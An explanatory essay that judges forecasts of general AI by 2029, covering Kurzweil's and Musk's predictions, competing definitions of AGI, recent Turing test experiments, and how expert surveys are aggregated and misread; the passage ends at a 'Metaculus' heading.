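# Will AI be general, and will machines communicate freely, by 2029? How to judge the forecasts

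## What the claim says and where the 2029 date comes from

Artificial intelligence (AI) means computer systems that do work for which people need intelligence, such as playing chess, translating a letter or finding the fault in a program. One forecast now in circulation is that by 2029 AI will have moved beyond narrow tasks and machines will communicate freely with each other. The wording has no clear author, but the date comes mostly from the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who described the world of 2029 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and has kept to that year ever since.

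### Narrow and general AI

Narrow AI works only on the one kind of task it was built or trained for. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could not have played checkers. Kurzweil noted in 1999 that computers already beat people at several narrow tasks, including diagnosing certain medical conditions and guiding cruise missiles, but could not describe the objects on a crowded kitchen table or summarize a movie.

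General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do most of the cognitive work people do. A language model is a system that learns from huge amounts of text to produce more of it. A single one can now write code, translate and plan a trip, which makes it more general than Deep Blue, which could only play chess. Whether it is general enough to count as AGI depends on the definition. Forecasters use different ones, so a forecast of "AGI by 2029" means little unless we know which definition it uses. On the loosest definition, AI only has to go beyond narrow tasks, so the first half of the claim has been true for some years, but the people who name 2029 mean something harder to achieve.

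An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to take a series of actions towards a goal. If a user asks for a cheap flight, a plain language model writes advice, while an agent searches the airlines' sites, compares prices and buys the ticket. Agents are relevant to the second half of the claim too, because much of the machine communication that people now have in mind is agents sending messages to other agents.

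### Two forecasts, each with a spread of years

The two halves of the claim need separate answers because neither implies the other. When a shopper taps a bank card, the terminal queries the bank's computer, a fraud-detection program scores the purchase, and an approval comes back, all without a person reading the messages. These machines communicate all day, but they are all narrow. If a company built a general AI and, out of caution, ran it on a sealed computer that only its own staff could type to, general AI would exist without communicating with any other machine. The halves are probably correlated, since more capable agents give companies more reason to connect them, but the whole claim can't be more probable than its less probable half.

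A serious forecast of either half of the claim gives probabilities for a range of years, because a single date doesn't show how sure the forecaster is. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines* includes a good example from August 2021. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, put the chance of AI that could automate scientific research at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. That leaves under 40% for the years between 2036 and 2060, and about a third for after 2100 or never.

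The forecaster's median is the year when the probability reaches 50%, here 2060. Headlines usually report only the median, which is the wrong number for judging a claim about 2029. Two forecasters can share a median of 2040 while one gives general AI a 25% chance by 2029 and the other gives it 3%.

### Kurzweil's 2029

Kurzweil's book describes the future in chapters set in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. He judges machines by the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A human judge exchanges typed messages with a computer and a person (the "foil"), and the computer passes if the judge cannot tell which is which.

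In the 2009 chapter, computers still fail the Turing test, though confidence is growing that they will pass within one or two decades. In the 2019 chapter, a fictional judge picks out the computer after about twenty minutes and finds it harder than she had expected. By 2029, computers "routinely pass apparently valid forms of the Turing Test", although people still argue over whether machine intelligence equals human intelligence in all its diversity. So computers first pass sometime in the 2020s. Kurzweil gives 2029 as a date by which this has happened because it is the next year he describes, thirty years after publication.

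The 2029 chapter also has a short passage on communication. Most of it describes how people will communicate, through holographic calls, sound projected to a precise point in a room, and direct connections to the nervous system. The sentence closest to the second half of the claim is "The majority of communication does not involve a human." Kurzweil added that when a human does take part, the other party is usually a machine.

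This is a forecast about volume, though he gave no unit, such as messages or bytes. He did not write that machines would communicate freely, in the sense of reaching any other machine without a person's permission. Elsewhere in the chapter he went beyond volume and described machines that "easily share knowledge structures with one another". As an earlier passage explains, once one artificial neural network has painstakingly learned something, engineers can copy its connection strengths to millions of other machines, so only one machine has to do the learning. Communication in his 2029 still has rules. In the dialogue that closes the chapter, a character mentions a workshop on microscopic robots that "have resisted the communication protocols", and the news has set off a few alarms.

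In 2002, Kurzweil bet against the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, who had predicted that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) gives the stake as $20,000. The rules, which Kurzweil published in *A wager on the Turing test*, call for three human judges, three human foils and one computer. Kapor's *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002) stresses that the parties exchange only text, so the computer must communicate through text at least as competently as a person. Kurzweil also wants a hard test, and on the Lex Fridman Podcast he asked for several hours of questioning by a judge who knows what computers can and cannot do. He was unimpressed when a chatbot called Eugene Goostman passed a different version of the test in 2014.

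By 2024 Kurzweil was talking about AGI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI forecasts who predicts no AGI by 2029, had taken an interview remark to mean that Kurzweil had moved his date back to about 2032. Marcus (2024) reported that Kurzweil emailed on June 22 to correct this. Kurzweil wrote that he had neither revised nor redefined his prediction. He defined AGI as "AI that can perform any cognitive task an educated human can" and still expected it by 2029. He added that equaling the best human poets was a higher bar and might take longer.

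That definition differs from the Turing test. A program could converse well for hours and still be unable to prepare a company's accounts, while another could do everything an educated person does and fail the test by answering too fast. Kurzweil has treated the two as arriving together, and told Science Friday's *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024) that in 1999 he had predicted both for 2029. His wording also varies. On Joe Rogan's podcast the same year, he said that by 2029 AI would "match any person", which taken literally includes the best poets.

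Kurzweil has not changed the date. In a January 2026 interview quoted in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, he said people would not be convinced that year: "Maybe 2027, 2028." He expected the matter to be settled by 2029. This is about as close as he comes to giving a range of years, and he attaches no probabilities to it. In September 2026, the Hungarian site itmania.hu reported that he still held to about 2029.

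### Musk's 2029

On May 30, 2022, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, told Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey that 2029 felt like a pivotal year. "I'd be surprised if we don't have AGI by then," he wrote, as quoted in The Next Web's *Why is Elon Musk too chicken to take a measly $500K bet* (2022), and he added that he hoped for people on Mars by then too. He didn't define AGI or give a numerical probability. Marcus offered him a bet the next day, and in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider* he reminded Musk of having said in 2015 that truly self-driving cars were two years away. Within days the offer had grown to $500,000, which Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) put up in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*.

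In 2024, Musk responded to Kurzweil's appearance on Rogan's podcast with a far larger forecast. He posted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human "next year" (2025) and "probably smarter than all humans combined" by 2029, FOX 35 Orlando reported. Fortune (2024) noted the change from his earlier forecast, which put "full" AGI no sooner than 2029. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025) reported that by late 2025 he was saying AGI might come as soon as 2026.

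So citing Kurzweil and Musk together as agreeing on 2029 is accurate only for what Musk said in 2022. Musk also made no forecast in these statements about machines communicating with each other, so that half of the claim rests on a few sentences Kurzweil wrote in 1999.

Musk gave a reason in 2024, in remarks that Marcus quoted in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. He said that the computing hardware devoted to AI was growing about tenfold every nine months, that there were also many software breakthroughs, and that "if you look at that curve it looks insane". Kurzweil makes the same argument more carefully.

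### The argument from computing power

Science Friday asked Kurzweil why he had been right when others had not, and he replied that he had a graph. The 1999 book gives the steps behind it.

1. The computing speed that $1,000 buys doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the late 1990s. The growth had already carried over from one technology to the next, so Kurzweil expected it to outlast Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors on a chip, which he thought would run out by 2020.
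2. The human brain has about 100 billion neurons with some 1,000 connections each, and each connection makes about 200 calculations per second. Multiplied together, that is 20 million billion (2 × 10¹⁶) calculations per second.
3. In 1997, $2,000 worth of neural-network chips could do about 2 billion calculations per second. Twenty-three yearly doublings multiply that by about 8.4 million, which brings it to roughly the brain's speed in 2020. For an ordinary $1,000 personal computer the year is 2025.
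4. Doubling every year means a thousandfold gain per decade, so by 2029 $1,000 buys the capacity of about 1,000 brains.

The arithmetic is fairly robust to errors about the brain. Kurzweil mentioned that other estimates were lower by a factor of ten to a thousand, but even a factor of a thousand shifts the date by only ten doublings, or ten years. A slower pace of growth matters about as much. If a doubling takes eighteen months, the crossing in step 3 slips from 2020 to about 2031. Eighteen months is roughly the long-run average in his own later figures, which rise from 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar in 1939 to 135 billion some 81 years later, or about 54 doublings.

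None of these steps produces the 2029 date. The hardware matches one brain in 2020 and a thousand brains in 2029, but the calculation doesn't show when the machine becomes intelligent. In the 2024 interview, however, Kurzweil said he had figured that human abilities needed "about a trillion calculations per second" and that this would come in 2029. In the book, a $1,000 computer reaches that speed in 2009, and the brain is 20,000 times faster. He may have misspoken in a live interview, but if the requirement can fall by a factor of 20,000 without changing the date, the date can't depend very closely on the graph.

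The weak premise is that enough computing power produces intelligence, because even a very fast computer needs the right program. In a 1999 review, *Where Shall the Mind Look for Itself?*, Stephen Talbott complained that Kurzweil presented his scenes of 2029 "as if it were merely the sober extrapolation" of known trends. According to Timelines Wiki, Bill Gates said in 2016 that human-level AI would take at least five times as long as Kurzweil thought.

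Kurzweil acknowledged in 1999 that matching the brain's capacity "will not automatically result in computers matching the flexibility of human intelligence", because the software matters just as much. One of the two ways he proposed to get that software was to scan a brain and copy its circuitry. He told The Christian Science Monitor in March 1999 that by 2029 scanners would be able to record every relevant detail of how a person's brain processes information. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* added that the resolution of brain scanning and the amount of brain data were each doubling about once a year, with working models of the brain following close behind.

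This reply supports the first exponential trend with a second one that has the same gap. Sharper brain scans and faster chips are both inputs, and neither measures how close a model of the brain is to thinking.

His other route has held up much better. He proposed training large neural networks, in combination with other methods, until they could understand written documents, and then having them read all the world's literature. Companies later built language models in a similar way. Kurzweil held that intelligence needs little more than "simple methods combined with heavy doses of computation". The range of things language models can do is substantial evidence that he was at least partly right, and it makes the premise much more believable than it was in 1999. But it doesn't show how much computation a machine will need to perform "any cognitive task an educated human can", and without that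 number we can't use the graph to predict a year.

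## Turning the claim into questions that can be checked

Two people who disagree about whether AI will have moved beyond narrow tasks by 2029 can't settle the matter until they agree on what would count. Forecasters therefore write resolution criteria in advance, which are the rules for deciding whether the event has happened. For general AI, the rules have to cover which tasks the AI must do, how well, at what cost, who decides that it has done them, and whether a laboratory demonstration is enough or the system must be on sale.

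The deadline also needs a rule, because "by 2029" could mean by January 1 or by December 31 of that year. Counting from early December 2026, the first leaves about 25 months and the second about 37. Kurzweil wrote in the rules of his bet with Kapor that the computer must pass "prior to the end of the year 2029". December 31 is the fairer reading, since the date in the claim comes mostly from him.

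With those choices made, the first half of the claim might become: "Will most members of a panel chosen beforehand agree that, on December 31, 2029, a company is selling an AI system that can do any cognitive task a well-educated adult can do, at least as well and for no more than five times what a person would cost?" People can object to every choice in that question, but it is specific enough to bet on. Forecasters have made these choices very differently.

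### The definitions in use

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers that used some of the most demanding definitions. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), for example, arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", including physical tasks. Respondents had to ignore anything for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. They also had to think of "feasibility, not adoption", so HLMI could arrive while everyone still had a job.

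Grace and colleagues also asked about the full automation of labor, when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two milestones should fall close together. But the combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for full automation. Changing the question moved the date by about seventy years, and Grace and colleagues don't know why. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and only the automation question came after others about particular jobs, including one the respondent expected to be among the last to be automated.

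The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and people with top records in forecasting tournaments. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a definition that leaves out physical work. The definition requires a commercially available system that does better than a professional who outperformed nine in ten colleagues in 2025. The system must do this in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, and cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. An AI that beat nearly all accountants on only 85% of accounting tasks would fail the whole test, even if it passed in every other occupation. The event that forecasters predict is that more than half of the institute's panel will agree that such a system exists.

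Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast two other milestones. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) exists, roughly, when a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. SAR covers only one profession, so a system could reach it while still being poor at law or medicine. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and Lifland and colleagues also describe it as AI that can automate all white-collar work.

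*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures AI against a person instead of the labor market. It defines AGI as AI that matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores ten broad abilities, each worth 10%: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. These abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from over a century of test results. A system counts as AGI when it scores 100%.

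OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in reading and writing and in mathematics, but zero for storing long-term memories. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that averaging lets a high score in one ability hide the fact that another is missing entirely. Hendrycks and colleagues concede this, and note that a system could score 90% with no ability to store memories. Because of the averaging, a score of 57% doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 57% of the way to AGI. The 100% threshold is unaffected, since it requires full marks in every ability.

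Of these definitions, this one is the closest to the one Kurzweil gave in 2024. His critic Marcus co-wrote this one, so it is about as close to common ground as the two sides have.

The other two definitions rely on the Turing test. Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, set a four-part test on the forecasting site Metaculus, and Manifold, a prediction market, carries a copy of the terms. A single system must do all of the following:

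1. Pass a two-hour Turing test in which the participants can also send images and audio, and the judges try to unmask the computer with difficult questions.
2. Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from written instructions and with suitable robot hardware.
3. Score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a set of questions from many fields of expertise.
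4. Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming tasks, with its first answer.

80,000 Hours pointed out in *Shrinking AGI timelines* that this test is both too strict and too loose. An AI that could do most remote jobs but lacked robotic skills would fail it, while one that passed might be unable to work on a long project or come up with a new scientific idea.

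The bet between Kurzweil and Kapor requires only that a computer pass a hard Turing test. Three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three people, for two hours per candidate, or 24 hours in total. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people. A program that seemed like an odd person could meet the first condition but fail the second.

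### What Turing tests of language models have found

Turing's own standard compared a machine with a man playing the same game. The man pretends to be a woman, and a judge tries to tell him from a real woman. Turing asked whether the judge would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. The often-cited pass mark of fooling 30% of judges in five minutes comes from a separate prediction Turing made about machines around the year 2000, as *Who are you?* (2026) notes.

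In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had each participant chat with a person and a program at once for five minutes, then say which was the person. The researchers told GPT-4.5 to act as an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. Participants picked it over the real person 73% of the time. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1, which had the same instructions, 56% of the time, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

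Without the persona, GPT-4.5 fell to 36%. Benjamin Bergen, one of the researchers, told UC San Diego in *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". He explained that the programs won by making mistakes as a person would, and that knowledge mattered little. He also thought models might need people to tell them how to seem human.

*A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) found nearly the opposite. The researchers followed Turing's instructions as closely as they could, set no time limit, and also ran the man-and-woman game for comparison. Judges spotted GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games but correctly told the man from the woman in only 16 of 37. The median game against the computer took about 12 minutes, and the researchers suspect that short time limits explain the earlier passes.

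I doubt that time explains most of it. In Temtsin and colleagues' own experiment, the length of a game had no significant effect on whether the judge was right. They also tested an older model and prompted it to answer in formal language. They report that when Jones and Bergen repeated their own test with 15-minute games, judges correctly picked out GPT-5 in only 41% of games and LLaMa-3.1 in 44%.

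A newer test also had no time limit. In May 2026, Segersven and Henttonen (*Cultural Competence in Context*, 2026) ran 36 games in Finnish, expecting ChatGPT 5.2 to do worse than in English. They gave it the same description of the game as the human players and had it write its own instructions, rather than writing a persona for it. At the end, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Judges did worst when they relied on language, because many took colloquial Finnish as a sign that a player was human.

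So a model can now work out for itself how to pass, at least in writing. The test had only 36 games, though, so the result is also compatible with judges being right nearly two-thirds of the time. The games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but judges asked only about five questions on average, far fewer than Kurzweil's judges could ask in two hours.

Speech was harder for the systems in *Human or Machine?* (2026). Listeners judged the systems' side of spoken conversations to be human at most 38% of the time, compared with 87% for people speaking English and 70% for people speaking Chinese. This could affect the Metaculus test, which allows audio, but not the bet, which uses only text.

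### The argument that general AI already exists

In February 2026, four academics at UC San Diego argued in *Nature* that language models already have human-level general intelligence. They were Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen (not the Bergen of the Turing tests) and David Danks. According to Johnson, who wrote the university's account, they begin by pointing out that we don't demand infallibility or mastery of every field from people, since nobody has either, and that the physicist Stephen Hawking's intelligence did not depend on being able to move.

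Chen and colleagues judge general intelligence in machines as we judge it in people, by what they do, using three tiers. The lowest requires adequate conversation. The next requires expert work, such as gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues held that the best models had met the lower two tiers, and that requiring more would disqualify most humans.

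In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied that good test results don't show the flexibility and reliability that the term AGI originally stood for. They cite an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but where the evidence was thin, people tended to hold back while the models gave confident answers. The objection is useful because a professional who can't tell when the evidence is too weak will make serious mistakes.

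They also played down AI's proofs of open mathematical problems, partly because some of those problems were more obscure than difficult. That now looks mistaken, since AI proved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics later in 2026.

Vannacci (2026) objected in *AI and the human mind* that we know language models work by predicting the next piece of text, which explains their behavior without assuming intelligence. This objection may matter to philosophers, but it has little bearing on a forecast about what machines can do. If a program does an accountant's work as well as an accountant, an employer can use it whether or not it is intelligent.

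The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) points out that Chen and colleagues switch from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the terms meant the same thing, which I think is the main problem. Their argument is about whether models have a quality that every ordinary person has. Most forecasts of AGI are about whether AI can do the work of nearly every professional, which no ordinary person can. Chen and colleagues could be right that models have this quality, and those forecasts would still be unresolved.

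Looser claims also circulated that month. A forum post called *AGI is Here* required AI to think, plan, achieve goals and be flexible enough to "meaningfully attempt most tasks a human can". A system could meet that last requirement and still fail at many of the tasks.

### Checking the models of December 2026

The table applies each definition to the strongest public models of December 2026, those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

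| Definition | Physical work? | Cost limit | What settles it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One system useful across many kinds of task | No | None | Everyday use | Met |
| Kurzweil–Kapor bet | No | None | Three judges | Undecided |
| Ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | No | None | Graders, 100% needed | Undecided |
| Four-part Metaculus test | Yes | None | Demonstration, developers' statement or committee vote | Undecided |
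| SAR | No | None stated | Nobody named | Not met |
| AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it | No | Five times human labor | Majority of the panel | Not met |
| TED-AI | No | None stated | Nobody named | Not met |
| HLMI and full automation of labor | Yes | Below human labor | Nobody named | Not met |

The weakest reading of the claim was already true of GPT-5, which scored 9 out of 10 for general knowledge, 10 for mathematics and 7 for reasoning about new problems.

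The bet is undecided because the published experiments used easier rules than the bet requires. They still suggest a model will probably pass before the deadline. In September 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) put the chance at 85%.

GPT-5 scored far below 100% on the ten abilities in October 2025, and Hendrycks and colleagues thought a full score was unlikely within a year. Their published scores end with GPT-5, so the newest models could be much closer. Memory is the first ability to check. A new employee who is told on Monday how the company formats its balance sheets still knows it on Friday, but GPT-5 had no way to learn such things and retain them.

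Robotics is the most doubtful part of the Metaculus test. 80,000 Hours described robotics as lagging in early 2026. A single demonstration would be enough for this part, but the same system would also have to pass the other three.

The best evidence that SAR and TED-AI have not yet arrived is that people who expect them very soon still treat them as future events. On November 10, 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 and gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. They had just moved their forecasts earlier after an outside assessment of progress inside Anthropic, so they were not judging by public models alone. A week later, Mowshowitz also wrote of both as future events in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026).

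That also rules out HLMI and full automation. If AI can't yet automate all white-collar work, machines can't do every task or every job.

The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is closer to being met, because it requires only 90% of the tasks in each occupation. The panel was still forecasting the event in spring 2026, and the median expert gave a 20% chance that a majority would not agree AGI existed even by 2100. Models have improved since then, but they would have to beat the 90th-percentile professional in every non-physical occupation, and habit is not the only reason people still hold those jobs.

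### Faults to look for

Definitions change without notice, sometimes within one document. The Forecasting Research Institute's main text compares AI with the 90th-percentile professional, but a footnote describes the same milestone as beating "the top human performance" on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks. The best tax lawyer in a country is much harder to beat than one who is better than nine in ten of the others, so a panelist who relied on the footnote should have given a later date. Definitions also change over the years, and people complain both that they get easier to meet and that they get harder. Quattrociocchi and colleagues accuse optimists of weakening the term AGI, while Hendrycks and colleagues observe that the criteria keep moving as AI masters tasks that once seemed to need human intellect.

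Mowshowitz lists several events that people mix up when they talk about timelines. They include the development of an AI with certain abilities, its effects on the physical world, and the moment when people can no longer change the outcome. These events could be years apart, so a forecast for one is weak evidence about another.

Vague qualifiers also make a forecast hard to check. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog complained that "virtually all cognitive tasks" means little until someone defines "virtually", and compared it to predicting when spaceships will travel at "almost" the speed of light. The last 1% can be harder than everything before it. The Forecasting Research Institute's figure of 90% is arbitrary, but people can at least check it.

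Whether an AI passes can depend on its cost. Suppose an AI does an accountant's work perfectly for $500 an hour, and a human accountant costs $50. It could count fully towards the ten abilities, which have no cost limit. It would fail the Forecasting Research Institute's test, which allows $250, and HLMI, which requires less than $50. If the price then halved each year, the same AI would meet the Institute's limit after one year and HLMI's after four.

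Finally, a system can pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to detect. The makers of Eugene Goostman, the chatbot that "passed" in 2014, presented it as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave judges a reason to excuse its poor answers. Companies can also train a model on questions very similar to those in the test. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording the questions to see whether the score drops.

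"A Definition of AGI" warns of "capability contortions", in which a strength covers for a missing ability. A model with no long-term memory can seem to have one if the user pastes all the earlier work into each new conversation. This works for an afternoon's task, but it becomes slow and expensive when the work builds up over weeks. A short test won't reveal the difference, so anyone who wants to know whether an AI can do a job has to watch it for about as long as the job takes.

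## Reading what experts forecast

Researchers have polled AI experts about human-level AI for well over a decade. Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) describes a poll from 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave "high-level machine intelligence" a 50% chance of arriving around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. In later surveys, researchers' forecasts have mostly stayed near the middle of the century. But several prominent people now expect AI to match or beat every human expert by 2030 or sooner.

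Published summaries often leave out the probability for the period through 2029, but a reader can usually estimate it from the numbers given.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts asked AI researchers almost the same questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The year by which they gave HLMI a 50% chance barely changed between the first two surveys, from 2061 to 2060. In the October 2023 survey, about a year after the launch of ChatGPT, it moved up to 2047.

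The early end of the forecast moved much less. In 2022 the combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2029, and in 2023 it gave the same chance by 2027. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyses the 2023 data and finds that the combined forecast reaches 20% in 2031. So in 2023 researchers gave HLMI roughly a 15% chance of being feasible by the end of 2029.

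AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. More than 1,000 researchers took part, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Their median estimate was that AI would not solve an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize kind until about 2054. AI solved one the same month the results came out. Mathematics may have been unusually easy for AI compared with other things people do, so this early result doesn't show that the researchers' dates for HLMI are equally far off, but it is a good reason not to treat those dates as current.

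### How thousands of answers become one date

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and none of them drew the curve that reaches 50% in 2047. Half were asked how many years it would take for HLMI to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely, and their median answers were 5, 20 and 50 years. The other half were asked how likely HLMI would be within 10, 20 and 40 years, and their median answers were 10%, 30% and 50%.

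AI Impacts then fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three pairs. This smooth curve has two adjustable numbers, one for its shape and one for how far it stretches into the future, so it can pass exactly through two of the pairs but usually not all three. The fitting procedure picks the curve with the smallest sum of squared errors in the probabilities, which sometimes fits two pairs well and the third badly. In one case that Adamczewski shows, a respondent thought the event 90% likely within 150 years, and the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. He replaced these curves with flexible ones that pass through all three pairs, which made little difference to the combined result.

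The last step matters far more. For each year *t*, AI Impacts took the mean of everyone's probabilities:

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

Here Fᵢ(t) is the probability, on respondent *i*'s curve, that the milestone arrives by year *t*. The 50% date is the year in which F(t) reaches 0.5. Using the median respondent's probability instead gives a noticeably different answer, especially for early years. Among respondents who estimated the chance of HLMI within ten years (by 2033), the mean was 18% and the median was 10%. About one in seven answered 50% or more, which pulls the mean up.

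For a claim about 2029, the mean forecast is more optimistic than the typical expert's. But using the mean makes sense if we have no idea which experts understand AI best, because it gives all their forecasts equal weight, including those of the minority who expect HLMI soon. The median largely ignores how confident that minority is.

The mean also has a weakness, because it barely changes when a doubtful expert becomes much more doubtful. Adamczewski gives an example in which two people answer 1% and 10%, for a mean of 5.5%. If the first person answers 0.1% instead, the mean falls only to about 5%, although that person now thinks the event is a tenth as likely. Another method, the geometric mean of the odds, would fall from 3.2% to 1.0%. But this method fails on the real survey, because many of the fitted curves are so close to 0% or 100% that a single one can decide the result.

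He chose the median, mainly for convenience, and had "very low" confidence that it was an improvement. He also pooled the HLMI answers with those on full automation of labor. The resulting curve reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. The published HLMI curve reaches 20% in 2031, so changes in the analysis alone made the 20% date 17 years later.

He also recommends showing how much respondents disagree. A quarter of them gave automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and a quarter gave it more than 60%. The narrow confidence band around the 2023 curve can hide this disagreement, because it shows only how precisely the survey measured the average opinion. With a sample this large, the band would be narrow even if no two researchers agreed.

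### How the question changes the answer

Forecasts from the fixed-probabilities group put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and those from the fixed-years group put it 34 years away. AI Impacts assigned people to the two formats at random, so a difference in knowledge can't explain a gap that size. Someone asked for the probability of HLMI within 10 years may give a low number because ten years sounds short, while someone asked when the probability will reach 10% may give an early year because 10% sounds small.

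Grace and colleagues found a gap of more than sixty years between HLMI and full automation of labor in all three surveys, and in 2023 it was about seventy. As a third approach, they asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it, then projected that pace forward. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, close to the HLMI answer and much sooner than the one for full automation.

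The 50% date of 2116 for full automation also averages the views of two camps, so it describes few respondents' views well. Adamczewski plotted the chance that respondents gave to full automation by 2080 and by 2100, and found one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%.

The wording matters less for 2029 than these dates suggest. Researchers in 2023 gave HLMI roughly a 15% chance of arriving by the end of 2029. They gave full automation less than 10%, a level their forecast doesn't reach until 2037. They thought both were unlikely by 2029 but well within the range of possibility.

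### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

Every month, the Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel that includes computer scientists, economists and technologists. In April and May 2026, it asked how likely it was that more than half of the panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in which year this would happen, if it happened at all. The median expert gave an 80% probability and, for the year, a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, who have top records in forecasting tournaments, also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

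The years are conditional forecasts. They leave out the one chance in five that the panel never agrees this century, so we have to multiply by 80% to get the overall probability:

- by 2039: 0.80 × 0.25 = 20%
- by 2050: 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%
- by 2065: 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%

The overall chance therefore reaches 50% around 2057. The Forecasting Research Institute's heading for this result includes the words "with a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", and a hurried reader will mistake 2050 for the overall median.

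The chance by 2029 must be below 20%. If the 20% accumulates evenly between the survey and the end of 2039, the chance rises by about 1.5 percentage points a year and reaches roughly 5% by the end of 2029. This estimate is rough because the published figures don't show how the panel spread its probability across those years.

Multiplying two group medians is also not strictly valid, since they may come from different people. Suppose three panelists give AGI before 2100 chances of 95%, 80% and 30%, and, if it does come by then, give it chances of 10%, 60% and 25% of arriving by 2039. The medians are 80% and 25%, which multiply to 20%. But the panelists' individual overall chances for 2039 are 9.5%, 48% and 7.5%, with a median of 9.5%. The shortcut is exact when the panelists most confident that AGI will come also expect it soonest, because the same person is then in the middle on both questions.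 That seems fairly likely in the real panel, so 20% is probably not far off.

The panel was also forecasting when it would judge that AGI had arrived. If a company released a qualifying system in mid-2029, panelists would still need to test it in many occupations and agree on the results, which could easily take until 2030 or later. AGI could therefore arrive somewhat earlier than these dates. The panel could also declare AGI too early, after an impressive release.

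The panel evidently thinks that getting AI to do a day's programming is much easier than getting it to do everyone's job. In the same survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. Superforecasters put the year at 2028. That leaves about twenty years between that milestone and agreement that AGI exists.

In an earlier question, from 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute described several scenarios for AI in 2030, including one with "rapid" progress, and asked what share of panelists would say that each came closest to what had happened. The average expert expected 23% to choose the rapid one. The institute's report first presented this as a 23% probability of rapid progress. After criticism in which a blogger called titotal played a large part, the institute restored the original wording in the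 report and in its forum post, *Introducing LEAP*.

The published 23% was an expected share of the panel, so it was compatible with anything from a 0% to a 46% chance that at least half the panel would choose the rapid scenario. An expert who was certain that exactly 23% would choose it would see no chance of a majority. Another might see a 46% chance that half the panel chooses it and a 54% chance that nobody does, which also gives an expected share of 23%. The 2026 question about AGI avoids this problem because it asks directly for the probability that a majority will agree.

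### Metaculus

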